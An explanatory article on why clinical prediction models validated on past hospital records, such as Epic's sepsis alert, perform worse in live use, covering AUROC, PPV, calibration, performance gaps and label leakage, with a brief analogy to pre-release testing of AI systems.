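# Why retrospectively validated clinical algorithms fail after deployment, and what that means for testing AI systems before release

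## How clinical algorithms are validated and what a deployment gap is

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as death, an infection or a blood clot during the stay. Some models are regression formulas with a dozen inputs, and others are neural networks that read scans. Hospitals use them to choose whom to watch more closely, test or treat. Before a hospital starts using a model, somebody has usually tested it on the records of past patients, whose outcomes are already known. This is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but a good result on old records does not guarantee a good result on the ward. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) cites the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely adopted alert that predicted poorly when outside researchers checked it. Developers of general AI systems are in a similar position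 when they test a chatbot or software agent before release, and medical researchers have already checked how well some of their own tests predicted performance in use.

### From old records to live data

A risk score from Duke University's three hospitals illustrates most of the usual steps in building and validating a clinical algorithm. *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* (Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital at the moment a doctor orders the admission. The researchers used 43,180 past admissions to the largest teaching site from October 2014 to December 2015. They built 195 inputs from the vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and demographic details recorded before each admission order. The records already contained the outcome, with deaths marked by a discharge status of "expired".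 In the training step, a learning algorithm fitted the inputs to the outcomes on a random 75% of the admissions.

The team kept back the other 25% for testing. This is retrospective validation, which means testing a model on past records whose outcomes are already known. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5, a perfect model scores 1, and the Duke model scored 0.87.

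A held-out test shows that the model has learned something that applies beyond the patients it trained on. It can't show much more, because the held-out patients come from the same site, months and database, so a flaw in the data affects both the training and test sets. *Challenges and recommendations for electronic health records data extraction and preparation* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes two such flaws: the inputs can include the outcome itself or data from after the moment of prediction. Either can make a held-out result look better than it should.

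Brajer and colleagues next tried the model on admissions from March to August 2018. The AUROC was 0.85 at the original hospital, and 0.89 and 0.84 at two community hospitals. Testing at a site that supplied no training data is external validation, which Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, call important but often neglected. The three Duke hospitals belong to the same health system, so this was an easier test than one at a hospital in another state with different software and different habits of ordering tests.

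All of this still used stored data. To make a prediction about a current patient, the hospital's software has to repeat every extraction and preparation step that the researchers ran on the archive, using only the data that has reached the system by then. Duke tried this from February to April 2019, running the model at five every morning without showing its output to anyone treating the patients. This is called silent deployment, and it is one form of prospective validation, which means testing on new cases as they arrive with the data available at that moment. The AUROC was 0.86 over 5,273 admissions, so the retrospective results held up in this case. However, the nightly data transfer took about four hours, and a score designed for the moment of admission arrived 5 to 29 hours after it, a delay that AUROC does not measure.

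Silent deployment can also catch severe failures. Kwong and colleagues tested a model that used ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones would need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on held-out images but 0.50 in the silent run, where it flagged every kidney. No child's treatment depended on these predictions. The team first suspected that the drop occurred because the new patients were younger, but adjusting for age and for left or right kidney barely helped. The main cause was the file format. The training images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team re-saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUROC rose to about 0.85.

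### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) say in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that there is no AUROC value above which a model counts as useful. A ward cannot act on a ranking alone, so somebody has to set a threshold above which the alert fires, and the measures that matter to staff depend on that threshold.

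Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves alone. Both start from the outcome, which nobody knows yet when an alert goes off. The positive predictive value (PPV) starts from the alert: it is the share of flagged patients who really have the condition, or will have it. PPV depends heavily on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is:

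PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a hypothetical example, a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is applied to two groups of 10,000 admissions, one in which 5% of patients have the condition and one in which 1% do.

| | 5% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 500 | 100 |
| True alerts | 400 | 80 |
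| Missed cases | 100 | 20 |
| False alerts | 950 | 990 |
| PPV | about 30% | about 7.5% |

In the higher-prevalence hospital, a nurse responds to between three and four alerts, on average, to find one sick patient. In the lower-prevalence hospital, the number is more than thirteen, and staff tend to stop checking when so many alerts are false. The model still distinguishes sick patients from well ones equally well in both hospitals. Its AUROC can be identical because the calculation compares cases with non-cases regardless of how many there are of each.

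Something similar happened at Duke on a smaller scale. The death rate was 3.0% in the 2014–2015 data and 1.6% during the silent run. With the threshold set to catch 60% of deaths, PPV fell from 12% to 8.5%, while the AUROC hardly changed. The lower death rate is enough to explain the whole drop in PPV.

Calibration, which AUROC does not measure, is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should turn out to have the condition. Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for ovarian tumours on 894 women. Its AUROC was high, at 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. They point out that dividing every probability by 100 would make women at extreme risk look safe but leave the AUROC unchanged.

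The Brier score combines ranking and calibration in one number. It is the average squared difference between each patient's predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. Interpreting the score requires a baseline, which depends on prevalence. A model that predicts the prevalence for every patient scores 0.25 when half the patients have the condition and 0.09 when a tenth do.

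None of these measures weighs the harm of a false alert against the benefit of a true one. Van Calster and colleagues recommend a measure that does, such as net benefit, which is the proportion of patients who are true positives minus a weighted proportion who are false positives. The weight is the harm of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true one. In the ovarian case, clinicians often accept up to nine unnecessary major operations for each cancer treated properly, so each false positive gets a weight of one ninth.

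### From accurate alerts to better outcomes

The Duke paper ends before any clinician acted on the score. Researchers at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital took a different one, for blood clots in young inpatients, all the way to a randomized trial. Walker, Creech and colleagues (2021), in *A Real-time Risk-Prediction Model for Pediatric Venous Thromboembolic Events*, had built it from past admissions and reported an AUROC of 0.904 in their validation group. (They call it the concordance statistic, which is the same quantity.)

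*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) analysed 17,427 hospital stays from the trial, which ran from November 2020 to January 2022. The software scored every patient daily and randomly assigned each stay to one of two groups. In the control group, doctors provided usual care. In the other group, a blood specialist reviewed patients with a predicted risk of 2.5% or more each weekday and, where it seemed safe, advised the ward team to start a preventive blood thinner.

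Once people act on a prediction, its accuracy becomes hard to measure, because if the drug prevents the clot, a correct warning is recorded as a false alarm. The investigators therefore measured accuracy only in the control group. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity 90%, a little better than the invented model in the table. But clots occurred in only 0.7% of stays, and of the 932 control stays that crossed the threshold, 50 involved a clot, giving a PPV of 5.4%, close to what the formula gives.

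Clots were no rarer in the group with the alerts, with 77 in 8,717 stays against 58 in 8,710 control stays, a difference that chance could explain. Ward teams had started the blood thinner in 74 of the 287 stays where the specialists advised it. Such a trial tests the model together with everything around it, including the advice, the doctors' willingness to follow it and the treatment, so a poor result does not by itself show which part failed. Null results are not the norm in the published literature. Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, found that 70 of 86 trials reported a positive result on their main measure.

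### The performance gap

The performance gap, or deployment gap, is performance on retrospective data minus performance on prospective data, using the same model and the same measure. Ötles, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, gave it a formal definition. If *p* is the measure, *f* the model, and *D*<sub>ret</sub> and *D*<sub>pro</sub> the two datasets, then

gap = *p*(*f*, *D*<sub>ret</sub>) − *p*(*f*, *D*<sub>pro</sub>)

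A positive gap means that the model did worse live. For the Brier score, where lower is better, one flips the sign first.

Their own case was a model at the University of Michigan that predicts *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that patients catch in hospital. They ran it silently for a year, over 26,864 stays, and compared the result with stored data from the year before. The AUROC went from 0.778 to 0.767, a gap of 0.011, and the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.033 to 0.056, so there may have been no gap in ranking at all. PPV, however, fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, more than a quarter of its value, although the infection was no rarer than before. It follows that "the" gap of a model does not exist until somebody names the measure. (Ötles and colleagues also split the gap into a part due to the passage of time and a part due to the data feed.)

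The Brier score also worsened, from 0.163 to 0.189. The researchers describe the calibration as fair, which seems generous. Infections occurred in about 0.6% of stays, so giving every patient a risk of 0.6% would score roughly 0.006. The researchers used the model's highest output for each stay, and those outputs may have ranked patients adequately, but they were not believable as probabilities.

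People use "failed in deployment" to mean different things. The performance gap is the difference between a model's performance on past data and on live data, ideally at the same hospital. A second comparison is between the developer's hospital and another hospital, which can be made entirely with old records, as Duke did with its community sites. A drop there is evidence that the model generalizes poorly to other hospitals, but it doesn't show whether the model would perform worse on live data at the original hospital. A third comparison is between accuracy and patient benefit, since a model can predict well without helping any patients.

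The Vanderbilt score shows why these should be kept separate. Its AUROC was 0.904 on past records and 0.799 in the trial's control group at the same hospital, a gap of about 0.1. The comparison is rough because the score changes daily and the two analyses may have used different days of the stay, but the trial's confidence interval (0.725 to 0.856) excludes the earlier figure. Neither figure measures how well the score would perform at another hospital. Closing the gap also would not have led to patients getting the blood thinner in the 213 stays where the ward team decided against it.

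### Predictive validity, and why medicine is a useful place to look

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts the later behaviour or performance it is used to forecast. It is related to the performance gap but distinct from it. A test that overstated every model's AUROC by 0.05 would produce a gap each time but would still identify the best model. A pre-release evaluation is any test of a general AI system done before release to help decide whether to release it. AI developers use these evaluations as hospitals use retrospective validation, and we can ask about the predictive validity of both.

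Measuring a deployment gap requires both the test result and what happened after deployment. Medicine is informative because both are sometimes available. Hospitals have used predictive models, they record deaths and infections whether or not a model is running, and researchers have published the comparison, even when it was unfavorable.

They have done so for only a small minority of models, though. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, reviewed 275 publications and found prospective and external validation uncommon. According to a University of Toronto analysis covered in HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), only 2.5% of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration had a link to a registered prospective trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global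 guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that silent deployments differ so much in method and choice of measure that their results are hard to compare. Hospitals that run and publish such checks may well be more careful than others, in which case the published gaps would understate the usual ones.

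## How deployed hospital prediction tools compared with their reported accuracy

The best-documented comparisons involve prediction models from Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts the company's share of the inpatient market at 41.3%. Epic trains the models on data from a small number of hospitals, and any hospital that uses its software can switch them on. Epic gives its customers accuracy figures for these models, and outside researchers have since tested several of them on their own patients.

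### The sepsis alert

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs. Early treatment improves survival, so hospitals want a warning. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, the company used data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a regression formula that gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83.

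In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalizations from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%. The model's AUROC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). At an alert threshold of 6, which is within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%). It caught 843 of the sepsis cases and missed 1,709. Its sensitivity was 33% and its PPV was 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

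MedCity News (2021) reported the AUROC of 63% as the share of patients the model classified correctly, which is a common mistake. At the threshold of 6, the model classified about 80% of stays correctly, while an alert that never fired would have classified about 93% correctly.

Staff also need to learn something new from an alert. Of the sepsis patients the model caught, 183 had not received timely antibiotics. The Michigan team considered this a small benefit over usual care because these patients made up only 7% of all sepsis cases. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic defended the model by citing the same 183 as patients a hospital might otherwise have missed. The model flagged 38 hospital stays for every one of these patients it found. Whether the benefit justifies the checking depends on how much work each check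 takes and how much the earlier antibiotics would have helped.

Epic also objected that the threshold was too low. The company said that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to screen broadly, that ward doctors and nurses would use a higher one, and that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. This is a reasonable complaint about the number of alerts, but it does not explain the AUROC, which covers all thresholds, and a higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases. Epic also cited earlier research with more favorable results. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (2019) had found the model moderately accurate in a five-hospital system in Colorado, and better than the early warning score the hospitals were using.

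The harder disagreement is about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing habits differ between hospitals and between services in the same hospital. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but that the two sides had defined the outcome differently. If so, some of the gap between 0.63 and 0.76 reflects the difference in definitions rather than a loss of accuracy.

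### Four other tools

Patel and colleagues searched for all external validations of Epic prediction tools published up to August 2025. According to their abstract, they found 22 studies with over 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. For each of the five tools with more than one study, they calculated a pooled AUROC, a weighted average that allows for real differences between sites.

| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC (95% interval) | AUROC reported by Epic |
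|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 (0.61–0.70) | 0.76–0.83 |
| End-of-life care (risk of death) | 3 | 0.76 (0.67–0.83) | 0.89 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 0.70 (0.68–0.73) | 0.73 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 0.62 (0.54–0.68) | 0.77 |
| Deterioration (intensive care or death) | 7 | 0.79 (0.76–0.80) | 0.80 |

All five pooled figures are lower than Epic's, but for the deterioration tool the difference is 0.01. A single outside study of a sixth tool, which predicts death in intensive care, found an AUROC of 0.89, compared with the 0.90 Epic had reported. So a model used at hospitals that had no part in its training can still perform about as well as its developer reported.

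Why did these two hold up? One guess is that their outcomes are easy to define. A death or a transfer to intensive care leaves a clear record, while people argue about whether a patient had sepsis. The trouble with this guess is that a missed appointment also leaves a clear record, and the tool that predicts those fell short by 0.15. (There were only two studies of it, and one covered only people with HIV.)

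Some of the other gaps depend on which patients the outside researchers chose. The end-of-life tool scored 0.82 in by far the largest study, of 215,731 people aged 65 or over, but 0.73 and 0.71 in two studies of cancer patients with about 2,150 people between them. The average is 0.76 because the pooling method gives small studies almost as much weight as large ones when results disagree this much. A hospital that wants to use the tool on older adults in general should probably expect a score closer to 0.82, which is about half as far below the reported 0.89 as the average in the table.

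The evidence that Epic's readmission tool performed worse than reported looks weaker still. Patel and colleagues describe Epic's interval as lying above their own, but the two meet at 0.73 after rounding. Their pooled data include 467 outpatients on long courses of antibiotics, for whom the tool was no better than guessing. At three Duke hospitals, the tool scored between 0.72 and 0.76, roughly what Epic reported.

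The evidence for the sepsis gap is stronger. The three studies cover 11 sites, and the best result was 0.72, below the bottom of Epic's range. But nine of those sites belong to a single hospital network and come from one study, and the other two results are both from Michigan. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) also cites a more favourable result that is missing from the pool, in which version 1 scored 0.83 against a definition that used diagnosis codes. Patel and colleagues worry that disappointing studies go unpublished, which would make their averages too high, but omitting the 0.83 result lowers the sepsis average.

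### The second version

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. It replaced the regression formula with many small decision trees whose outputs add up to a score, and it defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, a consensus definition common in research, instead of billing codes. Hospitals can also retrain it on their own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model locally. They used live data from the period right after each system switched it on. To compare sites, they chose a threshold for each that caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

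| Health system | AUROC | PPV, whole encounter | PPV, each prediction over four hours | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 13% | 2% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 26% | 2% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 25% | 4% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20% | 2% | 20.0% |

Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so three of the four systems matched or beat the developer's range and Michigan came very close. The old model ran silently and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and version 2 did better at every site. Because both versions were tested on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis, this is good evidence that version 2 is better.

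The PPV is low, and between 74% and 87% of the flagged encounters were false alarms. Dutta and colleagues report that Epic's own validation found a PPV of 14% to 20% at the same sensitivity, so the live figures roughly match Epic's and don't show a performance gap. The cause is again low prevalence, since sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of the encounters. A hospital could have anticipated this many false alarms from Epic's PPV, but not from the AUROC alone.

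The last column of the table matters for interpreting the reported sensitivities. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour if no complete blood count is available yet, because those scores are too erratic. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. An estimate of how much of a hospital's sepsis the alert will catch has to include these patients. Counting them all as misses lowers the sensitivity from 60% to about 42% at Michigan and 54% at Emory. The exclusion is defensible because a patient who arrives already septic leaves little to predict, but it makes the same 60% mean different things at different hospitals, depending partly on how fast each one draws and processes blood.

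Staff at all four systems could see the alerts, which may also have inflated the measured accuracy. The automated Sepsis-3 classification depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, which suggests that the effect was small. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running version 2 without showing staff the alerts at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts. They got an AUROC of 0.89 with the same definition, in the same range as the four systems with visible alerts.

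### Scoring patients or scoring predictions

The table has two columns for PPV because there are two ways to evaluate a model that makes a prediction every 15 minutes. A patient who stays for two days receives 192 scores. Researchers can reduce these to one result per patient, usually by checking whether the highest score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. Or they can evaluate each score separately by checking whether sepsis followed within some fixed time.

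PPV depends heavily on whether it is calculated per encounter or per score, and on the time window used. In the four-system study, 13% to 26% of flagged encounters involved sepsis. When Wong and colleagues assessed each score above the threshold, only 2% to 4% were followed by sepsis within four hours, so staff would have had to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts to find one case. The short window explains part of the drop. At Oregon, the median first correct warning came 10.3 hours before onset, so at least half of those warnings would count as false alarms under the four-hour rule. With the window extended to the end of the stay, staff would have had to evaluate four to eight alerts per case.

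Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that patient-level scoring also inflates the AUROC. They studied 31,951 hospitalizations at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals near Boston, where version 2 was running silently and without local training. Scoring each hospitalization once gave an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%, or six false alerts per true one. Scoring each prediction against the following eight hours gave an AUROC of 0.62 and a PPV of about 4%, or 24 false alerts per true one.

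Their explanation concerns which scores the patient-level method counts. It took the highest score from the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis, and the highest score from the whole stay for everyone else. Clinicians can't select scores this way because they don't yet know who will develop sepsis or when. The method also ignores false alarms raised more than eight hours before onset in patients who later developed sepsis. Patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with it, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm for many of them.

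This is a convincing criticism of the 0.86, but the 0.62 is not the model's true accuracy either. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them. This method gives a model no credit for correctly assigning new arrivals a higher risk than patients on their third day, although 72% of the sepsis cases began in the first 12 hours. Dutta and colleagues reported a prediction-level AUROC of 0.84, also over eight hours, for their locally trained version. Local training may explain some of the difference between 0.62 and 0.84, and the method of calculation probably explains some too.

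The number a hospital needs depends on how it plans to use the alerts. If a nurse adds flagged patients to a watchlist for the rest of their stay, one result per patient describes the work fairly. If every alert interrupts a doctor, the prediction-level PPV is more relevant because it measures the share of those interruptions that are correct. Hospitals often try to reduce interruptions by muting further alerts on a patient for some hours. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell to 0.53, hardly better than guessing. They suspect that early false alarms silenced later, correct alerts.

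### How much the definition of sepsis matters

To find out how much the dispute over billing codes could explain, a study would ideally change only the definition of sepsis and keep the model and patients the same. Dutta and colleagues did this with version 2 on 198,494 encounters, but they did not try a definition based on billing codes. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. The Medicare quality measure, SEP-1, requires general signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. The CDC's surveillance definition requires organ dysfunction and a sustained course of antibiotics.

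Sepsis-3 was met in 5,832 encounters, the CDC's definition in 3,881 and SEP-1 in 2,366. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the CDC's definition and 5.8 hours under SEP-1. AUROC was highest for SEP-1, at 0.94, followed by 0.89 for Sepsis-3 and 0.85 for the CDC's definition. At thresholds that balanced sensitivity against specificity, PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, at 11.4%, followed by 6.8% for SEP-1 and 5.9% for the CDC's definition.

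So changing the sepsis definition alone moved the AUROC by 0.09. Version 1 at Michigan had fallen short of Epic's range by 0.13 to 0.20, while its score of 0.83 elsewhere, measured against diagnosis codes, is at the top of that range. The definition probably explains much of the shortfall, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains all of it. First, version 2 was trained on Sepsis-3 but ranked patients best under SEP-1, so testing a model against a definition it wasn't trained on does not always lower its score. Second, Wong and colleagues used Sepsis-3 at all four of their systems, and version 1 still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. That difference of 0.19 between hospitals using the same definition is about as large as the entire shortfall. Settling the question would require testing version 1 on the same Michigan patients under both Epic's definition and the Michigan team's.

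### What else changed between the measurements

Most of these comparisons do not measure the performance gap in the strict sense. Epic's 0.76 to 0.83 and Michigan's 0.63 come from different hospitals and years, and are based on different definitions of sepsis. Ötles and colleagues could break the gap down for their infection model because they had past and live data from the same place. A customer with only the developer's summary figure can't do this.

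We also cannot tell from the four-system study which change closed the gap for version 2, because Epic changed the type of model, the outcome it learned from, some of its inputs and the option of local training in one release. At Tufts, the model had no local training, yet its patient-level AUROC of 0.86 equalled the top of the range that Epic had reported to Wong and colleagues. Local training may therefore have mattered less than the other changes, at least for that measure, although Tufts is only one health system.

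Researchers also disagree about whether to call these studies retrospective or prospective. The Michigan team described its 2021 work as a retrospective cohort study, but Patel and colleagues list it as prospective. Tuttle and colleagues call their study retrospective, while Dutta and colleagues call theirs prospective, but both studied silent deployments, in which the hospital's software computed scores on live data without showing them to staff, and the researchers analysed them afterwards. A reader who wants to know how a model performs on live data can check whether the hospital's software computed the scores at the time or the researchers computed them later from the archive.

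## Label leakage from outcomes and from clinicians' own suspicion

Label leakage occurs when a model's inputs already reflect the outcome, or a clinician's recognition of it, which inflates the model's measured accuracy. The label is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. Karandeep Singh argued that Epic's first sepsis model learned to predict clinicians' recognition of sepsis. If he is right, the model is a case of label leakage. The usual safeguard is the "no time machine" rule, which allows only information from before the moment of prediction. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this rule is not enough to avoid leakage.

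Leakage can come from data recorded too late, from inputs that are part of the outcome's definition, from evaluation windows counted back from the outcome, and from orders that clinicians place because they already suspect the disease. Using these orders breaks no timing rule, but a model that depends on them is of little use as a warning.

### Data recorded after the prediction

Hospitals use diagnosis codes for billing, and coders finalize them after the patient has left. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three models to predict death in hospital from these codes alone, using 422,534 admissions. All three had AUROCs between 0.97 and 0.98, higher than those of published models that used much more of the record. The codes that raised the predicted risk most included cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care.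 A scratched cornea was the 17th most important code in one model, perhaps because staff only record something so minor when the patient is in no danger.

The admissions came from MIMIC, a public database whose documentation warns against using codes this way. Among the studies that Ramadan and colleagues reviewed, 92 predicted an outcome of an admission, and 37 of those still used codes from the same admission as inputs. The review did not measure how much the codes improved each model's performance. Some records flag the conditions that were present on admission, but selecting codes by that flag does not solve the problem, because coders add it afterwards too.

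A silent deployment should expose this kind of leak quickly, because the codes don't exist yet when the live model needs them.

### Inputs that define the outcome

Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease from a few measurements, mainly blood creatinine, the filtration rate calculated from it, and urine albumin. A model given these measurements can reconstruct the diagnosis instead of predicting it. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) gave 19 studies a leakage score. The 14 high-leakage studies reported a mean accuracy of 95.5%, compared with 80.2% for the five low-leakage studies. The 95% confidence interval for the difference is 6 to 24 percentage points.

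Leakage probably explains only part of that difference. Eight of the 14 high-leakage studies used the same public dataset of 400 patients, and none of the low-leakage studies did, so the two groups differ in their patients as well as their inputs. Hossain and colleagues also tested the effect more directly by adding the diagnostic measurements to four models that had not used them. The models' accuracy, initially between 92.5% and 97.5%, rose by 1.25 to 7.5 percentage points.

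The scoring is also debatable. It penalizes creatinine even in a study that measured it before the outcome, where it may be a fair predictor of later disease, and it puts a study that used urine albumin in the low-leakage group. The review found no inputs recorded after the diagnosis, but most of the datasets had no time order that would reveal them.

*Label leakage unmasked*, a 2026 audit of autism screening models, describes the same circularity. Public datasets label people by their score on a questionnaire, and developers use the answers to that questionnaire as inputs. Silent deployment does not reveal the problem, because the questionnaire answers or the creatinine result are also available in live data. The model keeps scoring well but adds nothing to the test result that staff already have.

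### Windows counted back from the outcome

Researchers working with old records know when each event happened, so they can take, say, the six hours of data before it. For patients who never had the event, they must choose some other window. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common version of this problem, in which the records of patients with sepsis run from admission to onset while everyone else's run for the whole stay. Time since admission then helps a model distinguish the two groups, as does anything that tends to happen near discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator.

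Even researchers who set out to prevent leakage can introduce it. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints*, used clinical notes to predict whether patients would go home the day after spine surgery. For patients who did, they used only notes from the day of surgery. For patients who stayed longer, they used notes up to two days before discharge, so someone who stayed a week could contribute several days of notes. A note from the third day in hospital reveals that the patient did not go home the day after surgery, and it does not yet exist on the evening of the operation.

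Evaluators can avoid the problem by choosing prediction times in advance, such as six hours after admission, and comparing the predictions made at each time with later outcomes for every patient still at risk.

### Orders that reveal suspicion

A model scores a hypothetical patient using inputs that include recent orders. The software recalculates the score every 20 minutes and issues an alert when it reaches 6.

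| Time | Event | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The patient arrives with abdominal pain | 2 |
| 11:00 | A nurse finds the patient confused and breathing fast | 3 |
| 11:20 | A doctor suspects infection and orders a blood culture | 3 |
| 11:40 | The score now includes the culture order | 5 |
| 12:00 | The doctor orders antibiotics | 5 |
| 12:20 | The score now includes the antibiotics, and the alert fires | 8 |
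| 14:00 | Laboratory results show failing kidneys, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis | 9 |

Every input was in the record when the software used it. A standard evaluation takes the highest score before 14:00, which is 8, and counts this as a correct alert with 100 minutes' warning. But the doctor had suspected an infection an hour before the alert. If the evaluation includes only scores from before the culture order, the highest is 3 and the case counts as a miss.

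In *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) examined how much a model can learn just from what clinicians do. They trained models on demographic and admission details plus the first day's billing charges from 42.9 million hospital stays. A charge shows that someone ordered a test but not the result. The models' AUROC was 0.89 for death in hospital, compared with 0.95 for a leading published model that used full records. The corresponding figures were 0.82 and 0.86 for long stays, and 0.71 and 0.77 for readmission within 30 days.

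These results show that a high AUROC is weak evidence that a model has picked up anything the staff have missed. They don't prove that the full-record models relied on orders, since two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the patients and hospitals were different. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues also cite a finding that patients with an abnormal white blood cell count were more likely to survive three years, on average, than patients with a normal count from a test at a non-routine time. The timing reflected a doctor's worry, which was more informative about survival than the test result.

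A model that relies on test orders can also mislead. If a doctor orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal, the doctor can rule the condition out, but the patient's score may stay high because of the order.

### The sepsis model before anyone had acted

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how well Epic's first sepsis model worked before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan from October 2018 to December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis by either the CDC's or Medicare's definition. They counted orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or blood lactate tests, which doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is, as signs of suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders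 came before the patient met the sepsis criteria.

They gave each hospitalization its highest score within a window and tried three windows. Sensitivity and PPV are for Michigan's alert threshold of 6.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

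The 0.87 includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis, so it doesn't measure prediction. Kamran and colleagues note that other institutions found strong performance when they counted every score in a stay, which may explain some of the disagreement about this model. A PPV of 5% is about what a hospital would get by picking patients at random, since 4.9% of patients had sepsis.

The drop depended on the type of order. The AUROC was 0.53 when predictions were cut off at the blood culture order and 0.61 when they were cut off at the fluid order, with lactate and antibiotics in between. It was 0.49 with the cut-off at the first diagnostic order (culture or lactate) and 0.55 with the cut-off at the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids).

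The result for fluids probably means little. Only about 29% of the sepsis patients had a fluid order, and the median order came four minutes after the patient met the criteria, so this cut-off removed few predictions. Cultures mattered more than antibiotics, and an earlier cut-off does not obviously explain why, because the median culture order came 46 minutes before the patient met the criteria and the median antibiotic order came 55 minutes before. Kamran and colleagues suggest that doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Antibiotics are a less specific sign because doctors also give them for other reasons, such as preventing infection during surgery.

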